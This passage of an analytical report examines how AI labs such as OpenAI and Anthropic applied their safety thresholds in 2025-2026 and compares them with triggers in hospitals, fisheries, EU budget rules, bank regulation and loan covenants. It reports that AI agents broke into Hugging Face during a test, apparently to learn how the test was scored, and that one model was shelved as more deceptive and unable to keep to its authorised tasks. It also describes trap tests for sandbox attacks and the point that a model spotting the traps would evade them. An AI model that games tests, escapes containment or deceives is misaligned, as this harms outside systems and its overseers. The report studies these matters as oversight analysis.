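| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | To secure its research environments and extend its monitoring |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | It could not rule out the Critical level |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | To test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment |
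| 28 August | Restarted that run | The new requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release | Further tests of both |

By September OpenAI had much better evidence about the model. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. V8 is the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than its predecessor on the new version, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

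Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" such systems. The published examples cover only a few, so OpenAI had to generalise from them, and it chose the cautious interpretation.

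When OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra had crossed the threshold, it also concluded that the model's safeguards were sufficient, and the release went ahead. The provisional finding in August had therefore slowed the model more than the confirmation did. This is one reason to count "cannot rule out" as a crossing. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent the weeks between the two findings developing a Critical model under the old security.

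The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed than the evidence for the ability. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and other layers would have to catch the remaining requests, about 1 in 12. OpenAI also set traps, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, though a model that recognised the traps would also have avoided them.

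OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, calling it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, but limited the public version's use for cyber work. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to extend access later to more people working on defence. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate security work. The public could use the model for most other purposes, so crossing the threshold affected who received the dangerous functions more than whether OpenAI released the model.

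On 18 August, between the two findings, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework to combine the new monitoring, alignment and security requirements across training and release. It still judged Astra under the existing text, and the changes it described would add requirements. This is a better sequence than Anthropic's in May 2025, though we won't know whether the revision weakens any of the old requirements until the text is finished.

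### Rewording Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the hardest of these cases to follow because the company changed the wording twice in the months before finding that it had met the threshold.

Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, one way to reach the threshold was for AI to fit two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace and said the update did not significantly change the policy's substance.

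The April wording also replaced the historical period with a hypothetical comparison, how fast AI would have improved without much help from AI. In July, Anthropic added a historical comparison again. The table compares the April threshold with the version that replaced it on 8 July.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace required | Twice the pace expected without much help from AI | Twice that pace, and also twice the fastest pace sustained without such help over at least three model generations |
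| What the trend must suggest | It "could lead to" further acceleration | It "seems likely to lead to" further acceleration |
| Evidence that counts | What Anthropic observes or expects | The same |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the fastest sustained pace in the past was a 9-fold effective scale-up each year. Without AI tools, progress would now have slowed to 5-fold a year, but the tools raise it to 25-fold. This is twice the pace without them, because two 5-fold years multiply to 25, and about one and a half times the fastest sustained pace in the past. The lab has reached the pace required in April, but under the July text it would need an 81-fold year.

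Anthropic argued that AI tools which only offset a slowdown need not lead to runaway progress. That is sensible, and comparing progress with the past restores part of the February approach. But both July changes make the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made them when its models were getting close to it. In the private version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI might already be more than doubling the speed of its research. It would have found that possibility much harder to set aside under the April text.

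### Met in the prospectus, not in the system card

Until November, Anthropic kept finding that its models were below the threshold. In July it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. On 1 September it rated the risk from Mythos 5.1 in this area as low.

METR examined an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, and recorded its observations on 23 September. METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It found that the model performed substantially better than an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers, including a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. METR did the work without pay, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the published summary.

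Anthropic first warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 2 November while preparing to sell shares to the public (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 9 November, Anthropic stated in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold.

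As Zinner points out, the two findings are compatible. The system card covers one model, while the prospectus relies on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Since at least April, Anthropic's rule had allowed it to count expected progress, so the company did not need a new interpretation. The pace of progress is also a property of the whole company and its successive models, so a system card is an awkward place to judge it. Still, someone who read only the card would have got the opposite impression from an investor who read the prospectus a day later.

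Mowshowitz rejected the system card's finding, citing a METR report from a few days earlier which estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. AP (2026) described the same analysis as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, which compares its pace with the previous year's rather than with its pace without AI. Anthropic's staff already used AI tools in 2025, so twice the previous year's pace would be more than twice the pace without tools, unless something else, such as more chips or staff, would have sped up progress anyway.

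If the factor of 1.9 measured the pace of progress in Anthropic's own terms, a year of 9-fold progress would become one of 9^1.9, or about 65-fold. Doubling the pace would give 81-fold progress, and tripling it would give 729-fold. The central estimate therefore falls just short of the threshold, but much of the range is well past it. With evidence like this, it is easier to defend expecting to reach the threshold soon than stating firmly that it has not been reached.

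Anthropic made the determination itself, though METR's estimate may have influenced it. The prospectus also differs from a system card because American law lets investors sue over important misstatements or omissions in it. So Anthropic's lawyers had a reason beyond the safety policy to disclose a likely threshold crossing.

### What the finding changed

The finding did not require Anthropic to stop anything, and some of the safety work the policy ties to this threshold had begun long before. In April, Anthropic said it had already launched the ambitious security projects included in that work.

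Two further duties depend on whether Anthropic has a model past the threshold. One is the outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. Anthropic based its finding on future models, so this duty seems to start only with the first report on one of them. METR already had staff inside the company by then, so outsiders had some access in the meantime.

The other is the promise to delay development while Anthropic is clearly ahead. It covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the finding may satisfy the first half of the condition. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which is hard to get if American labs are as close together as Amodei believes.

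In practice, the finding therefore mostly informed people. That has some value, because a threshold that can be met on the basis of expectations gives governments and rivals notice before the model exists, which planners want from a trigger. But a trigger is also supposed to start an agreed response, and most of Anthropic's response was work it had already planned or begun.

### Three slowdowns for other reasons

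OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks because agents running on its models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. METR investigated and concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let each type of work resume once it was secure enough.

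OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of its reasons. On 18 August it cited both the attack and the findings about Astra as grounds for strengthening its safeguards. On 1 September it attributed the two-week pause to the attack and added that Astra had not been involved. The later account is more specific and fits the order of the security measures. The two causes are harder to separate for the largest training run, which stayed on hold for longer, because OpenAI wanted both safer environments and better evidence that its models were aligned.

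No capability threshold would have triggered this pause. OpenAI had already rated its models High for cyberattacks, and the framework tied safeguards to that rating. The failure came from the agents' behavior and from inadequate containment. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the agents were running in a test without those safeguards.

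Model behaviour also caused the second slowdown. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the newspaper, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date.

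OpenAI appears to have acted on a bad test result, since its official reason matches the reported details and it gave up a planned product. But this was not a public if-then commitment, because OpenAI had not published the score a model needed to pass, and outsiders learned of the rule only when a model failed it. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new version. Without the standard, outsiders can't tell how much the replacement had improved.

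Anthropic gave the most general reason for slowing down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

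The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic disclosed that it had met its research threshold, but the company's policy does not call for a six-week delay after a threshold is crossed. Amodei instead presented the measures as first steps towards following the principles he wants in legislation, which include limits on the pace of development. The same evidence of rapid progress may well have influenced both decisions, but the delay would still be a choice by Anthropic's leaders.

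The training delay may have little effect on the technology. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and smaller-scale research continued during the delay. The delay might matter more as an example, if competitors or legislators responded to it.

### Commitments that labs allegedly missed

Some of the clearest evidence of missed commitments comes from Anthropic's own review, reported in October 2024. Besides the tests it finished three days late, the company reported three shortfalls. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts. The tests in one field were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic also replaced its tests of autonomy with ones it considered better, although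 on one reading of the policy it should have amended the policy's text as well.

Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls posed more than a minimal risk. It dealt with the last two of these three, as it had with the late tests, partly by changing the rule. Each change had a sensible justification, but a reader who checks only whether a lab complies with its current policy would miss that the lab had found the earlier policy too hard to follow.

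The dispute over Google's commitments was about timing. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the pledges it made at the Seoul summit. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling that version experimental, but published its first safety document on the model only weeks later. The company told *Time* that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by outside testers. Both sides could be right about the facts, because testing a model and publishing the results are separate promises.

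xAI missed a date that it had set itself. The Midas Project pointed out that the company had promised a finished safety framework by 10 May 2025. The document appeared in August.

In February 2026, the same group complained that OpenAI was missing safeguards against misalignment on a model rated High for cyberattacks. The dispute was over how to read wording that OpenAI called ambiguous. The Hugging Face attack five months later shows that the missing safeguards could matter, though it does not settle who had read the text correctly. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring at the time did not cover every training and testing run in which models used tools, and it now requires monitoring of all such runs with its more capable models.

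### Crossings and slowdowns compared

The table includes only delays that the labs announced or news organisations reported. A lab could have postponed a release privately, so "none announced" does not prove that a threshold had no effect on timing.

| Case | Trigger | Judge | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out significant help with known weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None announced | Release with ASL-3 protections, after a late change to the security standard |
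| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Precautionary High rating in biology | OpenAI | None announced | Release with added safeguards |
| OpenAI, Astra, August and September 2026 | Could not rule out the Critical cyber level, then confirmed it | OpenAI | Several weeks for parts of development | Release with restricted cyber functions |
| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | Expected doubling in the pace of progress | Anthropic | None required by the finding | Disclosure to investors, and planned safety work continued |
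| OpenAI, training pause, summer 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Training resumed under stricter security |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | OpenAI | October release cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic, next model, November 2026 | Leaders' decision to improve security and alignment first | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Pretraining postponed to January |

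## How often triggers in other fields were missed, waived or overridden

Nobody can say how often AI labs respond as they promised when they reach their own thresholds, because this has happened only a few times and outsiders see little of what happens inside the labs. Hospitals, fisheries ministers, national governments, bank regulators and lenders have used written triggers for decades, and researchers have counted what happened when those triggers were reached. These counts can include warnings that people ignored without harm, which we would miss if we looked only at famous disasters like the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

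### Calls to hospital emergency teams

Many hospitals have a medical emergency team, a small group with intensive care skills who go to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. Ward staff should call the team when a patient meets any one of several criteria. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) lists those used at Dandenong Hospital in Melbourne, which included more than 30 breaths a minute, a pulse above 130 and low blood pressure that persisted despite treatment. Staff could also call because they were worried. This should be one of the easier triggers to obey, because the criteria are mostly exact and a nurse can check them in minutes, with no financial interest in the answer.

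*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the best-known trial, MERIT, which randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. Over six months, the hospitals with teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. But among patients who met the criteria for a call and later went into intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30 percent. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was about the same in both groups, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with teams and 5.9 without.

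MERIT therefore can't show whether the teams were ineffective or saw too few patients. Buist and colleagues favoured the second explanation. The protocol for a later trial in children, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, points out that nobody knows how many patients in MERIT met the criteria and came to no harm.

Two other studies did include such patients. In *Missed medical emergency team activations* (2013), Guinane, Bucknall and colleagues checked the records of 568 patients who left a private Melbourne hospital during one week. Of these, 82 had met the criteria at some point, and the team had seen three of them. In *Responding to medical emergencies* (2013), Bucknall, Jones and colleagues checked the vital signs of 1,688 patients at ten hospitals and found 55 who met the criteria. The researchers told the ward manager each time. The team reviewed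 none of the 55 within half an hour and only two within a day.

Both studies give a non-response rate of 96 percent, yet none of the 55 patients had a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care during follow-up. They were more likely than other patients to die in hospital (9.1 percent against 2.6 percent), but much of the difference seemed to involve people near the end of life, and 13 of them already had orders limiting their treatment. In the Melbourne study, the warning signs had disappeared within an hour in 37 patients. Nurses had started treatment or asked a doctor for help in 36 of the 79 cases that the team did not see. If any such step counts as a response, the failure rate among those 79 falls from 100 percent to 54 percent.

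British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score to combine a patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and other signs into one number. A score of 5 or more should normally lead to an urgent medical review. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) studied 765 admissions to respiratory care in Nottingham in the second half of 2019. Outside office hours, staff recorded 8,971 scores of 5 or more, and 586 of them (6.5 percent) led to an urgent review.

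That is about 49 high scores a day. If each review had taken 20 minutes, responding to every high score would have taken a doctor more than 16 hours a day. National guidance lets nurses use their judgement, partly because some patients have high scores even when they are stable. Staff also used their judgement to request 101 urgent reviews of patients who scored below 5.

Staff seem to respond more often to the most ill patients. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* (Ede, Pickworth and colleagues, 2025) covered patients in two English hospital organisations who had scored 7 or more. Staff followed the local rules for calling for help with 147 of 340 patients who survived without intensive care (43 percent), and with 36 of 50 who went into intensive care and died (72 percent).

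Nine studies reviewed in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) found that staff called the rapid response team late or not at all for 21 to 57 percent of patients who met the criteria. In one study, the most common reason was that bedside staff thought they had the situation under control. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 76 percent said they would call the responsible doctor before the team, and 15 percent feared criticism. At Dandenong, a man recovering from chest surgery died. Four junior doctors in turn had worried about him, but none called the team over 14 hours, and staff said he had looked "too well".

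Dandenong then trained its doctors to use the team and gave liaison nurses a larger role. Between 2000 and 2005, calls to the team rose by 46 percent and cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 to 0.66 per 1,000 admissions. The hospital had no control group, and an increase in do-not-resuscitate orders could explain part of the fall. A wider 2026 review, *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores*, found only low-certainty evidence that the scores reduce deaths, and the apparent benefit also came from studies without a control group.

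A prompt call can also come too late. Difonzo notes that several MERIT patients met the criteria less than 15 minutes before the event the team was supposed to prevent.

### Fishing limits above scientific advice

Each year scientists, mainly at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, advise the European Union on how much of each fish stock its boats can safely catch. Ministers from the member states then agree on legal limits. In the studies, any limit above the recommended catch counts as a failure to follow the advice, whether it is 1 percent too high or 100 percent.

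Carpenter and colleagues (2016) found in *Landing the blame* that ministers set fishing limits an average of 20 percent above the advice between 2001 and 2015. Spain and Portugal gained the most in percentage terms, and Denmark and the UK gained the most fish. A 2019 report also titled *Landing the Blame*, from the New Economics Foundation, the think tank where Carpenter worked, found that about two thirds of the limits between 2001 and 2018 exceeded the advice.

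The excess over scientific advice shrank over time. LSE's *Progress on overfishing is at risk* (2016) put it at 13 percent for 2016, when ministers exceeded the advice for 7 out of every 10 limits. The New Economics Foundation (2017) put the 2017 excess in the Atlantic at 6 percent, or more than 217,000 tonnes. Saving Seafood's *UK, Denmark, Ireland quotas well in excess of scientific advice* (2019) reported that ministers set 55 of 120 limits (46 percent) above the advice for 2019. But those 55 limits allowed up to 312,000 tonnes of extra fishing, so a lower share of excessive limits did not necessarily leave more fish in the sea.

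*Landing the Blame* (Carpenter, 2020) was the last report in the series. Later figures would be hard to compare with it because Britain has left the EU and the two sides now negotiate many of the limits.

Unlike the missed calls in hospitals, these were deliberate choices. The ministers knew the recommended figure and chose a higher one, often under pressure from fishing fleets at home. Some of those choices are easier to defend than the count suggests. Cod and haddock swim together, so following scientific advice to catch no cod could close the haddock fishery too. A small cod limit to cover accidental catches would still count as a failure.

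### European budget rules

EU governments have agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3 percent of national income and their debts below 60 percent, or moving towards that level. The *Compliance Tracker*, kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an EU advisory body, measures countries from 1998 to 2025 against these two rules and two others, on government spending and on the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy. A country complies with the deficit rule if its deficit stays within 3 percent, or exceeds it by no more than half a percentage point for a single year.

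The tracker records only whether the numbers were inside the limits, regardless of legal exceptions. From 2020 to 2023, for example, the EU let governments depart from the normal requirements because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis, but the tracker still counts a large deficit in 2020 as a breach.

By 2023, governments had complied in just over half of all cases in the database, averaged across countries, years and rules. Compliance also rose and fell with the economy, which made budgets look safer in good times than they were. A boom raises tax revenue, so the deficit may shrink even while a government makes spending promises it can't afford in a recession.

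The strongest response in the EU's deficit rules is a fine for a euro country that repeatedly fails to correct an excessive deficit. The EU never imposed one in the rules' first 25 years. It came closest in 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to correct their deficits, and then set both fines at zero. A country reaches that stage only after several warnings and chances to correct its budget, so not every breach should have led to a fine. But governments could reasonably conclude that a fine was unlikely.

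The debt reduction required for compliance has also changed. Until 2024, a country with debt above 60 percent of national income complied if it had reduced the excess by an average of one twentieth a year over three years. With a debt of 120 percent, the excess is 60 points, so the debt had to fall by about 3 points a year. Since 2025, a fall of 1 point a year has been enough for a country with debt above 90 percent. If the country in this example cut its debt by 2 points a year, it would have gone from breach to compliance without changing anything. The old pace may have been unrealistic, but a higher compliance rate after 2025 won't by itself show that governments have become more careful.

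Enforcement of the EU's new fiscal rules has started unevenly. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum* reports that the Board criticised the European Commission for relaxing its monitoring during the changeover in 2024. The Board's *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026) calls for rigorous enforcement but criticises the Commission's "mechanical" way of checking compliance. Just over a quarter of national budget watchdogs expect their country to fully meet its 2026 spending target, according to the EU IFIs Network, which represents them. Many expect compliance to depend on the margins of tolerance in the rules.

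### Bank capital triggers that came too late

American bank regulators once had wide discretion over troubled banks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. Its 1991 report, *Prompt and Forceful Regulatory Actions Needed*, proposed tripwires that would force regulators to act.

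The same year, Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action" when a bank's capital, which absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. A bank is undercapitalised if, for example, its capital is below 8 percent of its assets weighted by risk, and it must then submit a plan to restore its capital. Below 6 percent, it is significantly undercapitalised and faces tighter restrictions. If its tangible capital falls to 2 percent of total assets, regulators must generally close it within 90 days.

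The financial crisis was the first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell below one of these levels between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed. The law was meant to prevent losses to the deposit insurance fund, but all 270 failures caused a loss. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without reaching a trigger. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' losses.

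Regulators' failure to follow the triggers explains little of this. The Federal Reserve's inspector general and the inspectors of other agencies reviewed the same system and found that regulators had applied the triggers appropriately, but that the reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn had limited the benefit (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). Borrowers stop paying before a bank records the full loss, so capital often falls after other signs have worsened. Of the 270 failed banks that reached a trigger, 108 (40 percent) were already past the first level when they entered the process. Nearly half of all the failures came after two or fewer quarters below the first level.

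Regulators often had earlier warnings. Of 252 failed banks that GAO examined, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But listing a bank did not oblige anyone to act. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, regulators took no enforcement action against half until the last 180 days before failure, not counting actions under the capital triggers. That share fell to about 22 percent for the later failures in GAO's sample.

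GAO found that bad loans, too few assets that a bank could sell quickly, and heavy lending to one sector all helped predict failure one to two years ahead. But an earlier trigger sensitive enough to catch most troubled banks would also catch healthy ones, which might then cut lending or spend money on unnecessary corrective measures. Of the 29 experts GAO surveyed, 23 wanted to change the system, and each of their three favourite options involved this kind of trade-off.

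The capital triggers did have other uses. Regulators told GAO that the 90-day deadline helped them resist pressure to keep failing banks open. It also gave buyers time to inspect the assets, which led to higher bids. Some banks held extra capital to avoid reaching the triggers, a benefit that counting bank failures would not measure.

The weakness appeared again in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. Both had reported enough capital for the top category. Depositors tried to withdraw their money much faster than losses could appear in quarterly accounts. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found weaknesses in how regulators escalated concerns about banks. It also urged the Federal Reserve to implement legal requirements for acting before a bank's condition deteriorates, according to Banking Dive, and the Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed.

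### Broken loan covenants

A covenant is a condition in a loan contract, such as a company's promise to keep its debt below four times its annual earnings. If the company owes $400 million and its earnings fall from $110 million to $90 million, the ratio rises from 3.6 to 4.4 and the company has broken the covenant, even if it has never missed a payment. The lender may then demand immediate repayment but is not required to.

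Covenant breaches are common. The slides for *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* cite a count by the economists Nini, Smith and Sufi, who followed American public companies from 1997 to 2008. They found that 40.5 percent of the companies broke a covenant at least once, and that companies were in breach in 6.9 percent of the quarters studied. Companies in breach were only 4 percentage points more likely than others to disappear from the data, and their cash flow later recovered. They tended to reduce their debt, investment and payments to shareholders.

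Lenders rarely ignore a breach altogether. According to *Lender Forbearance*, the borrower usually pays a fee for a waiver, accepts a higher interest rate or renegotiates the loan. A lender that waives its right to immediate repayment has therefore often still responded to the breach. The 6.9 percent figure measures how often borrowers reached the trigger, not what lenders did next.

A lender's own finances also affect whether it waives a breach. *Loan Covenants and the Bank Lending Channel* (Chodorow-Reich and Falato, 2017) found that more than a third of the loans it studied breached a covenant in 2008 and 2009. Lenders in worse financial health were less likely to grant a waiver and more likely to make the borrower reduce the loan. Two equally sound companies could therefore be treated differently because one had borrowed from a weaker bank.

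Covenants have since become looser. By 2019, the average loan to an American public company had almost half as many financial covenants as in 1997, and they were easier to meet. As with the European debt rule, a fall in breaches may be partly due to a change in the rule.

Loan covenants and bank capital rules work in almost opposite ways. A covenant sets off a negotiation while most borrowers are still healthy, and the lender can respond in many ways. The capital rules prescribe severe action, but nearly half the banks that reached a trigger in the crisis had failed by the end of the period. A frequent early trigger can work if the first response is mild. A severe response tends to come with a late trigger, because people are reluctant to risk imposing it on a healthy bank.

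### The rates side by side

The table gives each rate with its denominator, the group of cases out of which the researchers counted failures.

| Count | Denominator | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, MERIT | Patients who met the criteria and later entered intensive care | No call to the team | 70% |
| Hospitals, Guinane and colleagues | 82 patients who met the criteria | The team did not see the patient | 96% |
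| Hospitals, Bucknall and colleagues | 55 patients who met the criteria | No team review within a day | 96% |
| Hospitals, Gonem and colleagues | 8,971 high scores | No urgent review | 93.5% |
| Hospitals, Ede and colleagues | 340 survivors, and 50 patients who died | Staff did not follow the local rules | 57%, and 28% |
| Fishing, 2001 to 2018 | EU catch limits | Limit above scientific advice | About two thirds |
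| Fishing, 2019 | 120 EU catch limits | Same | 46% |
| Budgets, data up to 2023 | Each country, year and rule | Numbers outside the limit | Just under half |
| Budgets, first 25 years | Excessive deficits | No fine | 100% |
| Banks, before the 1991 law | 72 cases | Response too weak, in GAO's judgement | 51% |
| Banks, 2006 to 2010 | 295 failures | The bank never reached a trigger | 8% |
| Banks, 2006 to 2010 | 270 failures that reached a trigger | The bank entered below the first level | 40% |
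| Loans, 1997 to 2008 | Quarters of company data | Borrower in breach, whatever the lender did | 6.9% |

An average of the last column would be meaningless. Some rows measure whether people responded, others measure whether the trigger gave enough warning, and the last row measures only how often a trigger occurred. The units also range from one reading of a patient's pulse to a year of a country's finances.

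The same records can give very different rates depending on whether scores or admissions are counted. In Nottingham, 93.5 percent of high scores led to no urgent review, while 57 percent of admissions (437 of 765) had no urgent review outside office hours. A patient who stays for a week can produce dozens of high scores but need only one visit. Pooling Nottingham with the studies of 82 and 55 patients doesn't help, because Nottingham supplies 98 percent of the cases and the combined rate is still 93.5 percent.

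For the same reason, these figures don't support a forecast for AI labs, such as "labs will ignore half of their thresholds". A lab may assess one threshold for one model a few times a year, and its response can cost far more than a doctor's visit. The fisheries ministers may be the closest comparison because, like labs, they know the reading, set the limit themselves and face pressure from people who would lose money. But the ministers set more than a hundred limits a year. Although they negotiate in private, the limits and the scientific advice are both public, so it is much easier to count how often they depart from the advice.

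### When waiving is the right decision

A trigger is a simple rule for a complicated situation, so it will sometimes call for a response that does more harm than good. A loan shows the calculation, here with invented numbers. Suppose a borrower has broken a covenant, and a lender that demands its money now would recover 70 percent of it. If the lender waits, a borrower that recovers will repay everything, and one that fails will repay 50 percent. If p is the chance of recovery, the lender can expect to get back:

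100p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 50p

This is more than 70 whenever p is above 40 percent. A lender who puts p at 85 percent should grant the waiver and can expect to recover 92.5 percent. A lender who puts p at 20 percent can expect to recover only 60 percent by waiving, and should demand the money. The right decision can therefore differ between two borrowers who broke the same covenant by the same amount.

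The calculation covers only the lender's money. If other people bear much of the cost when a borrower fails, the lender may be too willing to wait. Bank regulators had discretion taken away partly for this reason, since a delay could increase the insurance fund's losses. An AI lab that waives its own threshold also imposes some of the risk on other people, so a waiver that makes sense for the company may still be wrong.

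Hospital staff face a similar choice, but without a financial interest in it. Calling the team to a dying patient who has declined further treatment may only cause distress, and repeated calls about stable patients take doctors away from others. In Nottingham, 57.6 percent of urgent reviews led to a change in treatment, compared with 38 percent of those at a score of exactly 5. Staff had filtered out most of the high scores, so reviewing all of them would probably have changed treatment less often.

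A researcher can tell a sound waiver from an oversight only if someone recorded the reason at the time. Ede and colleagues note that the reasons for many decisions not to call for help remain unclear. A blank record could mean that an experienced nurse judged the patient safe or that nobody looked at the chart.

### What disasters leave out

Investigators usually learn about an ignored warning because something went wrong afterwards. If ignoring a warning makes disaster more likely, a study of disasters alone will exaggerate how often people ignore warnings.

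Suppose people receive 1,000 warnings, act on 800 and ignore 200. Disaster follows 1 percent of the warnings they act on and 10 percent of those they ignore.

| | Warnings | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| People act | 800 | 8 |
| People ignore the warning | 200 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 28 |

People ignored 20 percent of the warnings, but an investigator who reads only the disaster reports finds an ignored warning in 20 of 28 cases, or 71 percent. In general, if people ignore a share q of warnings, and disaster is r times as likely after an ignored warning, the share of disasters with an ignored warning is:

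qr ÷ (qr + 1 − q)

The investigator also misses the 180 ignored warnings that led to nothing. Without those cases, ignoring a warning looks almost certain to end badly, although in this example it does so one time in ten.

In the bank data, 569 banks reached a capital trigger, and 299 of them had not failed by the end of the period. Most of the 299 were still in trouble, so some probably failed later. Someone who studied only the 295 banks that failed would miss these cases and might conclude that a bank that reached a trigger was certain to fail, because 270 of the 295 (92 percent) had reached one.

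Studying only bad outcomes can also understate the failure rate, if people respond most often to the worst cases. In the records that Ede and colleagues studied, 36 of the 183 patients for whom staff followed the rules died, compared with 14 of the 207 for whom they did not. This puts r at about one third. Staff had evidently recognised who was most ill, so these figures do not show that calling for help was dangerous. A study of the deaths alone would have put the failure rate at 28 percent, compared with 53 percent for the whole sample. The sample itself left out patients who went into intensive care and survived.

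Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, examined 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital and found that staff had failed to activate the team properly in 22.1 percent of them. Because the study covered only calls that staff made, this figure excludes patients for whom nobody called. In the Melbourne study, such patients made up nearly all of those who met the criteria.

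The public record of AI labs has gaps of both kinds. Outsiders learn of a lapse when the lab reports it, a watchdog notices it or it ends in an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face. They rarely see a test result that staff explained away without consequences, or one that led a lab to quietly fix a problem. Calculating a rate would require a log of every time a model reached one of the lab's internal alert levels, with the date, the decision and the reason, including the times when nothing happened.

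## How fixed triggers are reinterpreted and when they hold

The counts measure how often people depart from a written trigger, and individual cases show how it happens. NASA managers waived a rule flight after flight. Two central banks replaced a numerical threshold when it was close to being reached. The World Bank bought insurance whose conditions did not fit the disaster that occurred, and famine analysts in Somalia issued warnings that nobody was obliged to act on. In two other cases, on American stock exchanges and along a river in Bangladesh, the response followed the trigger as planned.

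### Six waivers before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in June 1986 that the engineers who designed the joint had not expected any hot gas to touch the rings.

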